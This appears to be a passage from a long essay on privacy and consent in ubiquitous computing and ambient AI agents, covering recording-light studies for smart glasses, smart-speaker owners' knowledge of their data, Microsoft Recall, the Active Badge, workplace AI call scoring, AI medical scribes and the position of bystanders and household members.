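Keith Edwards and Bellotti, by then both at PARC, described two cases in which people found out late what a system had been doing. The first, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (Bellotti and Edwards, 2001), concerns PEPYS, a EuroPARC system that recorded people's movements and inferred what they were doing, often wrongly, without giving them feedback at the time. One of the two volunteered for a study of PEPYS and was surprised to learn that it had already been tracking her. She was a researcher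 in a building full of people who made such systems, so a visitor would have had even less chance of finding out.

In the second case, a system at Apple played sounds when other people opened the shared folders on someone's hard drive. The owners had chosen to share those folders, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers opened them, and some felt invaded. The owners now knew that someone had opened a folder but not who, which is an example of dissociation. People had been opening the folders anyway, so the owners' distress isn't a good argument against the sounds. But it suggests that agreeing to share something in general is different from knowing how others use it.

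Both cases are anecdotes, and the second rests partly on what the system's creator told Bellotti and Edwards. But the neglect these cases illustrate was common. Lahlou, Langheinrich and Röcker (2005), in *Privacy and Trust Issues with Invisible Computers*, cite a 2002 survey of designers in the European Union's Disappearing Computer project. Some designers considered privacy an abstract problem, or one that didn't yet matter for prototypes, while others left it to cryptography or to politicians.

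### Eight questions about glasses that remember conversations

The MemoMind One, a $399 pair of glasses from the Chinese projector company Xgimi, is a good test of the framework. It has microphones, speakers and a small display, but no camera. If the owner switches on a feature called Memory, the glasses record speech for as long as the owner wears them, and a phone app turns the recordings into daily summaries.

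In *You Don't Want Smart Glasses That Record Everything You Say*, Pero (2026) tested such glasses for Gizmodo. Most of what they logged was banal, but the app also described Pero's state of mind after a tiring day and noted a new restaurant in the neighbourhood, along with two others with the same owners. The summary of a talk with a friend included what she had said about a friend of hers who was spending a lot of time with one of her exes.

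The table puts the eight questions first for the wearer and then for the friend.

| Question | Wearer | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: feedback | Knows that Memory is on | At most a light, or a word from the wearer |
| Capture: control | Can switch Memory off or take the glasses off | Can stop talking or ask the wearer to stop |
| Construction: feedback | Reads the summary, but not how the app produced it | None |
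| Construction: control | Has some settings for what the system keeps | None |
| Accessibility: feedback | Can search the record, but must consult the company's terms to learn who else can | None |
| Accessibility: control | Decides whom to show the summary | Depends on the wearer's discretion |
| Purposes: feedback | Sees the advertised uses, such as reminders and a journal | Can only guess |
| Purposes: control | Can stop using the product | Can reproach the wearer, if she ever finds out |

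Reviewers disagree even about the first of the friend's questions. Pero says the glasses have no outward sign of recording, whereas PhoneArena's *MemoMind AI glasses* says a light shows anyone nearby that they are recording. Either way, the friend learns almost nothing about the rows below the first two. The wearer learns more, but only because the product's purpose is to provide summaries. Engadget's *XGIMI MemoMind One review* argues that the recording undermines Xgimi's claim to have protected privacy by leaving out the camera. Bellotti and Sellen's framework supports this criticism, because removing the camera changes only what the glasses capture.

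The people the friend was talking about are even worse off, because they weren't in the room and no light or spoken warning could have reached them. People have always gossiped about others without their knowledge, but normally without leaving a searchable transcript.

### Do people notice recording lights?

Glasses with cameras usually have a small light that shows when they are recording, and manufacturers have tried to stop wearers from covering or disabling it. Meta's white paper *Bystander Privacy* (2025) says that the company enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, made it blink and disabled recording when something covers it. In July 2026 Meta also began to shut off the camera if someone had destroyed the light (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, 2026). Wearers could still start filming and then cover the light, according to Android Authority's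 *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). Google's new smart glasses, due on 10 December 2026, will also stop capturing if the wearer covers the light (Pogorelec, *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, 2026).

Even a recording light that nobody can disable only works if people see it and understand it. The journalist Brian X. Chen took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on trails and in parks. Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes his report that nobody looked at the light or objected. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since, as Chen says, it's rude to stare at a stranger's glasses or comment on them.

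*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos by people who wore such glasses, found that the light was hard to see by day. Many bystanders who did see it didn't know what it was for, partly because they expected the blinking red light of a video camera. One wearer praised the glasses as "sneaky" because a fiancée who disliked being photographed by phone didn't notice them. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) had already found that people could notice the light without understanding it. A wearer of Snapchat's glasses said that people kept asking about it.

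The largest of these studies, *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is a survey in China in which 293 people answered as bystanders and 232 current or potential users answered as wearers. Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered the lights sufficient.

| Reason the light is insufficient | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
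| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who don't know the device | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Wearers can cover it | 41.3% | 30.6% |

These are opinions about lights and don't measure how often people notice them. Wang and colleagues had also shown all participants where the light was and explained what it meant, which doesn't happen for real bystanders, and most participants were highly educated. Still, wearers have little reason to exaggerate the light's faults, and they were no less critical of it than bystanders.

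Of the alternatives, a sound was the most popular, supported by 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers. EuroPARC's staff had also preferred sounds, and their reason applies even more strongly on a street, where people may be facing the other way. Meta has rejected this option. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company argues that a shutter sound loud enough for people nearby to hear wouldn't be practical for glasses.

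### What a light cannot show

Even a recording light that everyone saw and understood would address only part of one of Bellotti and Sellen's eight questions, the one about feedback on capture. The light can show that a device is recording, but not whether it is taking in sound, pictures or both, or who is in the frame. EuroPARC's monitor did better because it showed people their own image.

The light gives people no control over capture either, though someone who notices it can turn away or object. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN story from November 2026, raises the question of what people are supposed to do once they know someone is recording them. Bystanders have to notice the recording before they can refuse it, but whether they can then refuse is a separate problem.

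The light also shows nothing about construction, accessibility or purposes. It blinks the same way for a holiday snapshot as for a picture that someone will run through face recognition, and it doesn't show who will see what was recorded. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a lawsuit alleging that workers in Kenya saw wearers' intimate moments while reviewing material to train Meta's models. Some of those wearers were presumably filming themselves, so they may have known they were being recorded but been surprised by who could see the footage. Contractors may sometimes review what users share with Meta AI, after Meta has filtered it to remove identifying information.

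Meta has also narrowed what its light means. The white paper separates "active capture", in which the wearer saves a photo or video, from AI features, in which the camera helps a model answer a question. The light comes on only for active capture, except on the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses from 2023, where the hardware doesn't allow the distinction. For AI features, the glasses instead blur faces and number plates automatically and don't save the images to the wearer's gallery, according to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*.

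Meta defends this choice by arguing that if the light blinked during every AI interaction, people would get used to it and stop noticing when someone was taking a photo to keep. This is the conflict between perceptibility and unobtrusiveness again, and Meta is probably right that people tune out constant signals. But the white paper includes no test of this claim, and a second kind of signal for AI features would avoid the confusion without turning the light off. Blurring may protect people better than a light does, but they can't tell that it has happened. Wang and colleagues point out that bystanders who don't know about such processing continue to distrust the device, however well the processing works.

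An agent with a memory can use a picture only for a moment and still keep information from it. Meta is reportedly testing "super-sensing" glasses that would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask what they had seen or heard. According to the *Financial Times* report that Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises, Meta would not store the raw recordings, and executives have discussed leaving the recording light off. The plans may change. But if the glasses can answer questions about last Tuesday, they must have kept some record of that day, even if it isn't a photo. A bystander may well care more about a written note of whom they were with than about a blurred picture.

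Leaving the light on all day wouldn't solve this. If a device senses continuously, its recording light never changes, so people learn no more from it than from seeing the glasses. RAVE's sounds worked because they marked the beginning and end of something short. Designers of ambient agents could look for similar events, such as when a new person joins a conversation or when the agent decides to keep what someone said.

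### What people can learn after the recording

Bellotti and Sellen put capture first because people who know about it can adjust to whatever might follow. This was sensible when people could fairly easily imagine how a recording would be used. It is much weaker when a system can keep conversations for years and newer models can analyze them for things neither speaker considered. Someone can decide not to mention an illness, but can't know which remarks about sleep and appetite a later model will combine to infer it.

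An older case shows that people can know their data is being collected without knowing how it will be used. Lahlou and colleagues describe Robert Rivera, who slipped on spilled yogurt in a Los Angeles supermarket, injured his kneecap and sued. Rivera said that a mediator urged him to settle, warning that the store would otherwise reveal how much alcohol he bought, which it had recorded through his discount card. A court dismissed the lawsuit for lack of evidence, and nobody may ever be able to verify his account of the threat. But although Rivera knew that the store collected data whenever he used the card, that didn't warn him that the records might be used against him in a lawsuit.

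When information is used after it is sensed, people need feedback at that later time too. In *Privacy Mirrors*, Nguyen and Mynatt proposed systems that show people the history of their information as well as its current state. In their example, a shared calendar called Augur, users could see who had looked at which of their entries, how recently and from where. They suggested three levels of detail: one useful fact at a glance, more on a longer look, and answers to questions for people who wanted everything.

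A conversation recorder could do this for its owner with a light that shows at a glance when it is recording, and a list of what the agent stored that day for a longer look. The owner could then ask which conversation led to a particular reminder and which programs had read it since. This would answer most of the questions about construction and accessibility, and with it Apple's users would not have been surprised.

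It would do much less for the friend, who has no account to log into. To show her what the glasses had kept about her, the system would have to recognise her, which means collecting more data about her. Showing her the recordings would also violate minimal intrusiveness if it exposed the owner's other conversations. Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty when they had ten pairs of researchers and experienced wearers assess twelve privacy technologies. Systems that let people trace a recording to whoever made it also require someone to give up some privacy by proving who they are.

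What EuroPARC learned about people applies almost unchanged to ambient agents. If researchers forgot about an open camera with a colleague's face next to it, people will forget about a microphone that gives them no visual cue. Wearers may forget sooner than the people around them. In the Chinese survey, wearers became less concerned about privacy as they got used to the glasses, while bystanders' concern stayed high. Toby's lesson about hidden cameras also still holds, because it depends on how people judge intentions.

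EuroPARC's answer to the question of purposes does not carry over to Pero's case. Bellotti and Sellen accepted that no technology could control why people wanted information, and relied on colleagues to restrain one another once they could see what was going on. That works in a building where everyone eventually meets in the Commons. Pero's friend can put social pressure on Pero but not on Xgimi, and Pero can't put much on Xgimi either.

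## Consent by the person who uses the system

Pero switched on the Memory feature of her glasses herself, so she had agreed to let them record her conversations. It is much less clear that she had also agreed to let an app assess her state of mind.

Consent is a person's agreement to something before it happens. It is informed if the person knows what the system will capture, what it will do with the information and who will receive it. It is specific if it covers particular uses and excludes any the company adds later. It is revocable if the person can withdraw it and the system then stops. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also requires that consent be freely given, which is impossible if refusing carries a penalty. In Bellotti and Sellen's terms, feedback makes consent informed and control makes it revocable.

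### Langheinrich's principles

Marc Langheinrich, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, was among the first to ask how anyone could obtain this kind of agreement in a room full of sensors. His *Privacy by Design* (2001) proposed six principles for designers: notice, choice and consent, anonymity or pseudonymity, proximity and locality, adequate security, and access and recourse. He drew them from the fair information practices behind most privacy laws and from a 1995 European directive, which he read as forbidding almost any collection of personal data without explicit consent. He overstated the legal point, because the directive also allowed other grounds, such as a company's legitimate interests, but the practical question of how to obtain consent didn't depend on it.

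Websites get consent by having people press a button. Many ubiquitous computing devices have no button, and Langheinrich pointed out that someone walking down a busy street could face requests from hundreds of them. Pressing OK on a phone each time would annoy almost anyone. A digital signature could prove whose consent it was, but not that the person knew about it, because her software agent might have signed in the background. This was hypothetical in 2001, but an AI agent that can use a web browser can now accept a shop's terms for its owner.

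Langheinrich also thought that consent required a real choice. If people can only take an offer or leave it, he wrote, getting their consent "comes dangerously close to blackmailing". If an office building tracks visitors to guide them around, a visitor who declines should still be able to come in, and the building should be able to stop tracking that person without shutting the service down for everyone else. A system that records meetings could mute anyone who had not agreed to be recorded. The Classroom 2000 project at Georgia Tech used a simple version of this idea, recording the teacher clearly and the students in deliberately low quality.

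Langheinrich doubted that notice and consent would always be practical, so he included proximity and locality in his list of privacy principles. Under proximity, a coffee cup that records conversations would work only while its owner was present. Under locality, information collected in a building would stay in that building. Both limit the harm even if nobody reads a notice. Systems now often violate locality, since a request someone speaks in their kitchen routinely leaves the house.

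### Why one agreement at set-up fails

The buyer of a smart speaker agrees to its terms once, on the day they unpack it, when they want it to work and have not yet lived with it. The speaker may then listen for years. Herakovic (2021), in *User Perceptions and Privacy Information in the Smart Speaker Onboarding Process*, argues that companies have not properly considered set-up as a way to tell owners about privacy, even though it is their first contact with the device. Better explanations at set-up would help, but they cannot describe the conversations that will take place near the speaker years later.

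The owner also doesn't know what will happen to the information afterwards. *Privacy In Context* (Ackerman, Darrell and Weitzner, 2001) describes a hypothetical conference room that requests the identities of two people walking in so that it can set a comfortable temperature. They can refuse. If they answer, they can't find out what else the temperature program will do with their names, or which other programs are running in the room. They have control only during the request, and if the room recognises them by camera instead, they have no chance to refuse.

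Part of this problem has a technical solution. A room can adjust its temperature without identifying the people in it, so their devices could send their preferences anonymously. This works less well for an ambient agent, which is useful largely because it can link preferences to particular people.

Palen and Dourish's *Unpacking “Privacy” for a Networked World* (2003) gives a more basic reason why a single agreement fails. It draws on the social psychologist Irwin Altman, who saw privacy as something people continually adjust, being more open in some situations and more closed in others. More privacy isn't always better, because too much of it isolates people. How much they want depends on who is there, what they are doing and what they think will happen to the information. The paper especially emphasizes time, because people speak with a present audience in mind, but a record can reach a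 future one. A message posted to Usenet, an early internet discussion system, may have suited its writer at the time but embarrass them years later.

On this account, a privacy setting records what someone decided at one moment, but people keep remaking that decision. They could update the setting, but Ackerman and colleagues expected that they wouldn't want to, because sensors produce far too much data for anyone to manage piece by piece. In *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp*, Moran, Luger and Rodden (2014) called existing approaches to consent "outdated and inappropriate" for ubiquitous computing and presented several replacements.

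The standing permissions EuroPARC's staff gave through Godard are a partial counterexample, since they made people more willing to be seen. But each permission covered only one kind of connection, and people heard a sound whenever someone used it. A standing permission can work if it is narrow and people keep noticing its effects, whereas a smart speaker's terms are broad and their effects are mostly hidden.

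### What smart-speaker owners knew and did

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) had 17 smart speaker users keep diaries for *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, then interviewed them and 17 people who didn't use a speaker. Some users had thought about trading privacy for convenience, while others were resigned to losing privacy. They rarely used the privacy controls, which didn't fit their needs.

For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019 through a browser extension. The extension played back up to five recordings chosen at random from each owner's account, so people were judging things they or their families had actually said.

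Only 48.3% of the 116 owners knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely. Another 41.4% thought the companies kept them for a while, and 4.3% thought they didn't keep them at all. Fifty-one owners knew that they could review their past recordings on a web page, 28 of those knew that they could delete them there, and nine had ever deleted any.

When they heard the recordings, many people disagreed with the default, which was to keep them forever. They found this unacceptable for 47.4% of the recordings, but would have accepted a company keeping 90.8% of them for a week. One owner wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice."

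Most owners may not have minded. Almost 72% had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, and those who knew they could delete recordings but hadn't done so thought the recordings were too mundane to bother with. I would take them at their word about requests for a song or a timer, but we can't infer much from this about a device that records conversations. More than 10% of the recordings were unintentional, and some owners deleted recordings for that reason. An ambient agent that listens all day would mostly collect speech that nobody addressed to it.

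The sample probably also overstates how much owners know. Malkin and colleagues recruited through an online job site, where people tend to be younger and more technical, and anyone very worried about privacy may have refused to install the extension. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* summarises a survey that found slightly more activity. In that survey, 11% of users had deleted their history and 26.8% didn't know they could.

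In *What's up with Privacy?* (2017), 47% of respondents said they muted their device's microphone, whereas only 7.8% of the owners in the 2019 survey mentioned turning off the microphone or unplugging the speaker to protect their privacy. These figures are hard to compare because the 2017 survey asked directly about muting, and people also muted devices that kept answering when nobody had spoken to them.

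Many owners who want to be sure their speaker isn't listening unplug it. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes research in which most participants preferred unplugging to muting, because they didn't trust the mute button and a muted speaker is no longer hands-free. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) attributes this distrust to the button not making clear how it stops the microphone. An unplugged speaker plainly can't listen, but it has to restart before anyone can use it again. Owners therefore have to give up the whole product for a while to withdraw consent in a way they trust.

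Users' understanding had not improved much by 2026. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) studied older adults who used voice devices and found that every participant, including one who ran her own website, was unsure who could access their data. Another supposed that "Amazon has something to do with that". The account owner can play back anyone's requests to the device, and developers of outside apps received only transcripts, but the researchers could not establish what Amazon's employees could access. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), which compares how voice assistants handle data, likewise lists Alexa's anonymisation as unclear. If specialists can't find out how the data is handled, an owner's consent is not informed, even if they read the terms carefully.

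### Two settings that moved

Even owners who understood their settings could lose them. On some Echo models, US customers who used Alexa in English could turn on an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The speaker then converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon only the text. In March 2025 Amazon told these customers that the option would end on 28 March because Alexa's new generative AI features relied on processing in its cloud. Amazon moved them to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which sent their speech to Amazon, and promised to delete the audio after processing it.

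The two settings have similar names but offer different kinds of protection. Under the old one, Amazon never received the audio, whereas under the new one, owners have to trust Amazon to delete it. People who had bought a speaker partly for the old option could accept the change or stop using Alexa, a choice Langheinrich compared to blackmail. Amazon gave notice, and the cloud models need more computing power than a small speaker has, but the company still revoked an informed and specific choice that owners had made.

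Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of Windows computers, the Copilot+ PCs. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft stored the pictures on the computer itself, in keeping with the principle of locality, but planned to turn Recall on by default. Security researchers soon showed that malicious software could read the text Recall had extracted from the pictures.

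In June 2024, before the computers went on sale, Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and opening it would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check. A few days later it withdrew Recall from the launch for further testing. Recall reached general release in April 2025 as an opt-in feature. Users can pause it, exclude particular apps and websites, and delete what it has saved.

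Few speaker owners ever changed their settings, so the default mattered more here than any later setting would have. It took pressure from security researchers and the press to change that default. Individual buyers could hardly have negotiated the change, since they had not yet been asked for consent. Even the improved version relies on one decision to cover everything that will ever appear on the screen, including messages from other people.

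### Agreeing to actions and to memories

Recall only collects data, as did most of the systems that Langheinrich and his contemporaries had in mind. An ambient agent also acts, and a user who lets it listen hasn't necessarily agreed to what it does with what it hears. For example, someone may be happy for an agent to overhear a conversation about cancelling dinner but not want it to cancel the dinner.

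For *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (2022), Malkin, Wagner and Egelman had pairs of people talk in front of a simulated assistant that listened continuously. In interviews afterwards, the participants worried much more about the assistant doing something they disapproved of than about what would happen to their information. Purchases were the main concern, followed by messages to other people. One participant feared that the assistant would cancel a plan "without hearing the end result" of the discussion. This is partly because people can see an unwanted purchase but rarely see what a company does with their data. The finding is better evidence of what people notice than of what could harm them.

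Consent to an agent's memory is harder to define than consent to recording, because an agent stores conclusions as well as recordings. Deleting a recording may leave behind a summary of it, a preference the agent inferred from it, or a rule the agent now follows. To withdraw consent properly, a person would need the agent to find and remove all of these. An agent may also treat an old remark as permission. For example, if someone said "just order more when we run out" last spring, the agent might apply it to a product that has since doubled in price.

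Many users of today's chatbots already misunderstand what happens to their data. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research showing that people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls, and that many had mistaken expectations about opting out of model training and about what deleting their data would do. It also cites users who assumed that a chatbot worked like a search engine, and so did not consider that a model might memorise what they typed.

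People are also reluctant to pool their data in advance. Americans surveyed for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers, but not their e-mail, search history or the data on their devices, even for features valued at $200. By contrast, one of the VisionClaw researchers had imported years of records into the agent's memory. People often accept a technology once they use it, even if they rejected it in a survey, so the survey probably underestimates how many will eventually pool their data. Still, it suggests that an agent shouldn't treat permission to use one source as permission to use the rest.

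### Permission by action, purpose and time

Recent proposals replace a single broad agreement with several narrower ones, divided by what the agent will do and what it will use the information for. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, recommend separate consents for household agents, points at which a person must approve the next step, and delegation that people can always take back. They concede that work on consent for proactive agents is still mostly theoretical.

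*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that look after a person's health or learning over long periods. It proposes that the agent keep only what it needs for an agreed purpose, in a form the person can correct. Routine, low-risk tasks that are easy to reverse might need almost no supervision, while health and other high-stakes decisions may call for explanation and consent. In one example, an older person misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, but may also have refused it deliberately, in which case another reminder would override that decision.

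The long-standing objection to narrower permissions is that users get more requests and stop reading them. Phone apps used to ask for all their permissions at installation, and a study that Malkin and colleagues cite found that only 17% of users paid attention. Phones then switched to asking when an app first tried to access the data. This helped, although people often wanted to refuse later requests from an app they had approved once.

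Malkin and colleagues tested whether this approach would work for an assistant that listens all the time. They recruited 23 pairs of people, mostly couples and relatives, and asked them to plan a dinner, a weekend and a holiday over a video call. A researcher secretly played the assistant, putting search results and requests for permission on a shared screen. If someone mentioned Hawaii, for example, the screen might show a request to let the weather app share that word with its server. The pairs tried three arrangements, and the researchers described a fourth to them.

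| Arrangement | How it worked | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | A request for each piece of speech that an app wanted to send | Everyone found it annoying |
| Rules | People could also choose "always allow" or "always deny" for one app and one kind of information | Some liked the control, but nearly half were confused about what a rule covered |
| Learning | The assistant asked once or twice, then appeared to predict the answer | A slight majority preferred it to rules |
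| Auditing | The assistant would approve everything, and people could check afterwards | Popular, especially with people less concerned about privacy |

The researchers also included requests that made no sense, such as a bedtime-story app asking for part of a conversation about dinner. Participants refused most of these but approved just under a quarter, mainly because they weren't paying attention or had got used to saying yes. That is a high rate for sessions of five or ten minutes, and the habit would be stronger after a year. Inappropriate requests would also be harder to spot if they came from an app with a plausible reason to ask. People who did notice mostly took the request for a mistake, like Siri mishearing them, rather than an attempt to get their data.

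Software that learns a person's choices can make fewer requests by guessing the answers. Ackerman and colleagues suggested something similar in 2001, with software that would consider what a person chose the last time they were in the same place, or what their trusted colleagues chose. A good guess saves effort, but it is only a prediction that the person would agree, and they may never know that the question came up. Reviewing the guesses afterwards could make up for this, but only a minority of the participants opened the review page, mostly out of curiosity.

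Rules keep the decision with the person, but their main fault in the study was vagueness. Some participants couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to what they had just said. Others disagreed about how long the permission lasted. One assumed that a permission "was good for just that day" and would then reset, which is a sensible expectation, and a daily reset is easy to build. A rule could also include an end date, such as letting an agent order groceries from one shop, up to a set amount, until the end of the month.

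The agent could then ask for consent only on the few occasions that people said they cared about, such as spending money or writing to someone else. Each request still interrupts the owner, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily they could undo a mistake. Owners are more likely to think about their answer if the agent asks three times a week than if it asks three times during dinner.

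## People who never agreed: family, visitors, bystanders and employees

An agent asks its owner for permission, however well it words the request. Nobody asked the friend whose gossip ended up in Pero's daily summary, and she got nothing in return. Pero couldn't have consented for her, because people can consent only for themselves, except in a few cases, such as parents consenting for young children.

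Assistants built on language models add to the problem because most are designed around one user's instructions, preferences and history. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved and identifies 118 risks. Some of these people use the assistant themselves, for example through a shared account. Others never use it, but its microphone picks up their voices or the owner's e-mail mentions them. An agent that can read its owner's messages, e-mail and calendar may combine them to infer sensitive facts about a friend.

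People who never used the assistant made up only 23 of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues counted. These counts show what researchers have studied, not how often people are harmed. A microphone that someone wears all day probably picks up the voices of far more people than use it.

### Employees and the Active Badge

Olivetti Research, a laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed the Active Badge to help its receptionist find people. Weiser's automatic diary relied on this kind of badge. *The Active Badge Location System* (Want, Hopper and colleagues, 1992) describes a 40-gram square, 55 millimetres wide, that staff clipped to a shirt or belt. Every 15 seconds it sent an infrared code to sensors on the walls and ceilings. A screen listed each person with the nearest telephone extension and the percentage chance of finding them there. Users could also type commands to learn more.

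| Command | What it gave the person asking |
|---|---|
| FIND | A colleague's location, and where they had been in the last five minutes |
| WITH | The other people near that colleague |
| LOOK | Everyone near a particular place |
| NOTIFY | A sound the next time the system detected that colleague |
| HISTORY | A summary of that colleague's movements over one hour |

The designers left some areas unmonitored, and they deliberately kept no permanent record of anyone's location.

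Want and colleagues write that most people react with horror when they hear that location-tracking badges may come to their workplace. Olivetti's 32 staff were concerned too. Management asked everybody to wear a badge for two weeks and made it optional after that. During the two weeks, far fewer calls went to the wrong person, and the main laboratory stopped getting a stream of calls for people who weren't there. Staff went on wearing their badges. People at four more sites, including PARC and EuroPARC, were also worried at first and became less so after a short period of use. The laboratory's successor eventually counted more than 1,500 badges and 2,000 sensors, according to AT&T Laboratories Cambridge's *The Active Badge System*.

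This account comes from the developers, who don't report how many people kept wearing the badge or why. Some may have found their fears groundless, and others may have got used to something they still disliked. Want and colleagues argue that people can't judge a location system until they have worked with it for a while. That is a good reason for a trial, but it also means staff had to wear the badge before they could properly decide whether to wear it.

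The sociologist Richard Harper found less agreement when he studied how laboratories received the badge. *Why people do and don't wear active badges* (Harper, 1995) describes a large corporate laboratory where one group strongly opposed the badges and another strongly favoured them. These attitudes helped hold each group together, and some had a "sacred or semi-sacred" character. Showing the opponents that their calls would reach them faster would therefore not have addressed their objection. An earlier study of two laboratories, *Locating systems at work* (Harper, Lamming and Newman, 1992), related the use and control of location information to people's roles in the "moral order" of the workplace.

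Researchers were also unusually well placed to refuse. Harper (1992), in *Looking at ourselves*, treats them as a professional group with rights and privileges, and says their resistance to systems that might change the hierarchy sets laboratories apart from other workplaces. Want and colleagues limited their favourable conclusion to "professional people responsible for their own work time".

Wearers who wanted to be left alone could also leave their badges on a desk, and the system would place them there. "The location system tracks badges and NOT people", Want and colleagues wrote. They thought this option might be important in making the system acceptable, though as far as they knew few people at Olivetti used it.

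A later Cambridge system, the Active Bat, located people by ultrasound. Its researchers used game theory to analyse why people did or didn't wear it, then built applications to attract more wearers. The number of wearers rose, according to *The Carrot Approach*. This is a fair way to win people's agreement as long as refusing puts them at little disadvantage. But once most colleagues wear a locator, anyone without one is harder to find than everyone else, so the disadvantage of refusing grows even if no manager insists.

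Today's systems give workers fewer ways out. Burger King announced in 2026 that it was introducing Patty, a chatbot in its staff's headsets. Patty tracks whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you, and alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Cashiers can't leave the headset on a desk, because they need it to take orders. They also can't accept the soda alerts and refuse the manners checks, since both come through the same device. Customers never agreed to Patty either, and it has to listen to their conversations with cashiers to judge the cashier's half.

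Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI built on OpenAI's technology to score its staff's customer calls against more than 50 criteria. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that employees and unions are worried, while managers say the system only supports operations. Unlike the badge, which showed where an engineer was, these systems assess how people speak.

Co-op's employees know about the scoring and object anyway, so secrecy is not the only problem. In Bellotti and Sellen's terms, they have feedback without control. Secrecy does make things worse, and Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee surveys, argues in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that it is what turns listening into monitoring. Even without secrecy, it is hard to see how an employee could freely consent to a system that the employer has already decided to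 use.

### Patients and clinicians

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical notes, so the clinician types less and can look at the patient more. But the recording may include an illness the patient has told nobody else about, and a family history covers relatives who aren't in the room. An employer that kept the recording could also use it to score the clinician, much as Co-op scores its staff.

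Under US federal law, one participant in a conversation can usually record it without telling the others, so in most states a doctor's own consent satisfies the law on recording. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations, and people recorded illegally in California can sue for $5,000 per violation. A video call between states can fall under both kinds of rule. PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) says that bots that take notes in workplace meetings complicate these consent laws, and Chen and colleagues note that meeting platforms also differ in how they notify participants. The simplest way to comply is to ask everyone for consent each time.

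Jose Saucedo sued the hospital group Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025 (*Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*). He says that staff recorded his routine check-up that July with a scribe made by the company Abridge, and that he learned of it only when he read his notes online. According to the lawsuit, the notes stated that he knew about the recording and had agreed to it. He denies this, and wants to represent other patients as well.

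These are allegations, but they raise the same problem as Langheinrich's digital signatures. If a template or model can add a consent statement to the notes, that statement isn't evidence that anyone asked for consent.

A clinic is one of the easier places to get consent to record. There are usually only two or three people in the room, the recording has a clear beginning, and a patient who refuses can still have the appointment while the doctor types the notes. Patients may feel awkward about refusing a doctor whose help they need, so it matters how the doctor asks. But if a clinic can't manage to ask, someone wearing a recording device at a party is unlikely to.

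### Family members and visitors

In many homes one person buys the devices, installs them and holds the account. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington studied homes with several users and found that this person tends to end up with more control than the others. The others may be able to ask a speaker for music but not see its recordings or change its settings. Often this happens just because one person enjoys setting things up, but in an unhappy relationship it lets one partner watch the other.

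Sharing the account doesn't solve this, because everyone can see everyone else's requests. Chen and colleagues describe people who shared a chatbot account, sometimes just to split the cost. These users left out sensitive details, deleted their history or moved to private accounts because others might look. Some used the history to check on each other, and private questions about a disagreement could later be used in a confrontation. In families, parents read their children's prompts or required permission before use. Most people would accept some supervision of a young child, but it is much harder to justify for a sixteen-year-old asking a chatbot about sexuality.

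Ambient agents can also expose people to each other without anyone looking at a log. In one of the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, a shared voice assistant could reveal something sensitive one person had said when another later asked it a question. In others, assistants attributed one person's history to someone else, or mistook a nearby voice for the main user's and changed the request. RAVE's designers at EuroPARC avoided much of this by giving each person separate preferences, which was easy because each had their own office and workstation. An agent in a kitchen first has to work out who is speaking, so protecting people from one another requires identifying them more reliably.

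Visitors know even less. *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality* (O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which visitors to smart homes could not judge the consequences of data collection or express their preferences. A dinner guest can ask the host to unplug the speaker with only a little awkwardness. A cleaner or carer is both a visitor and an employee, and might lose the job by asking.

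### Strangers and recording glasses

Strangers have no relationship with the wearer to rely on. They may not know the wearer's name, and may leave before anyone can ask them anything.

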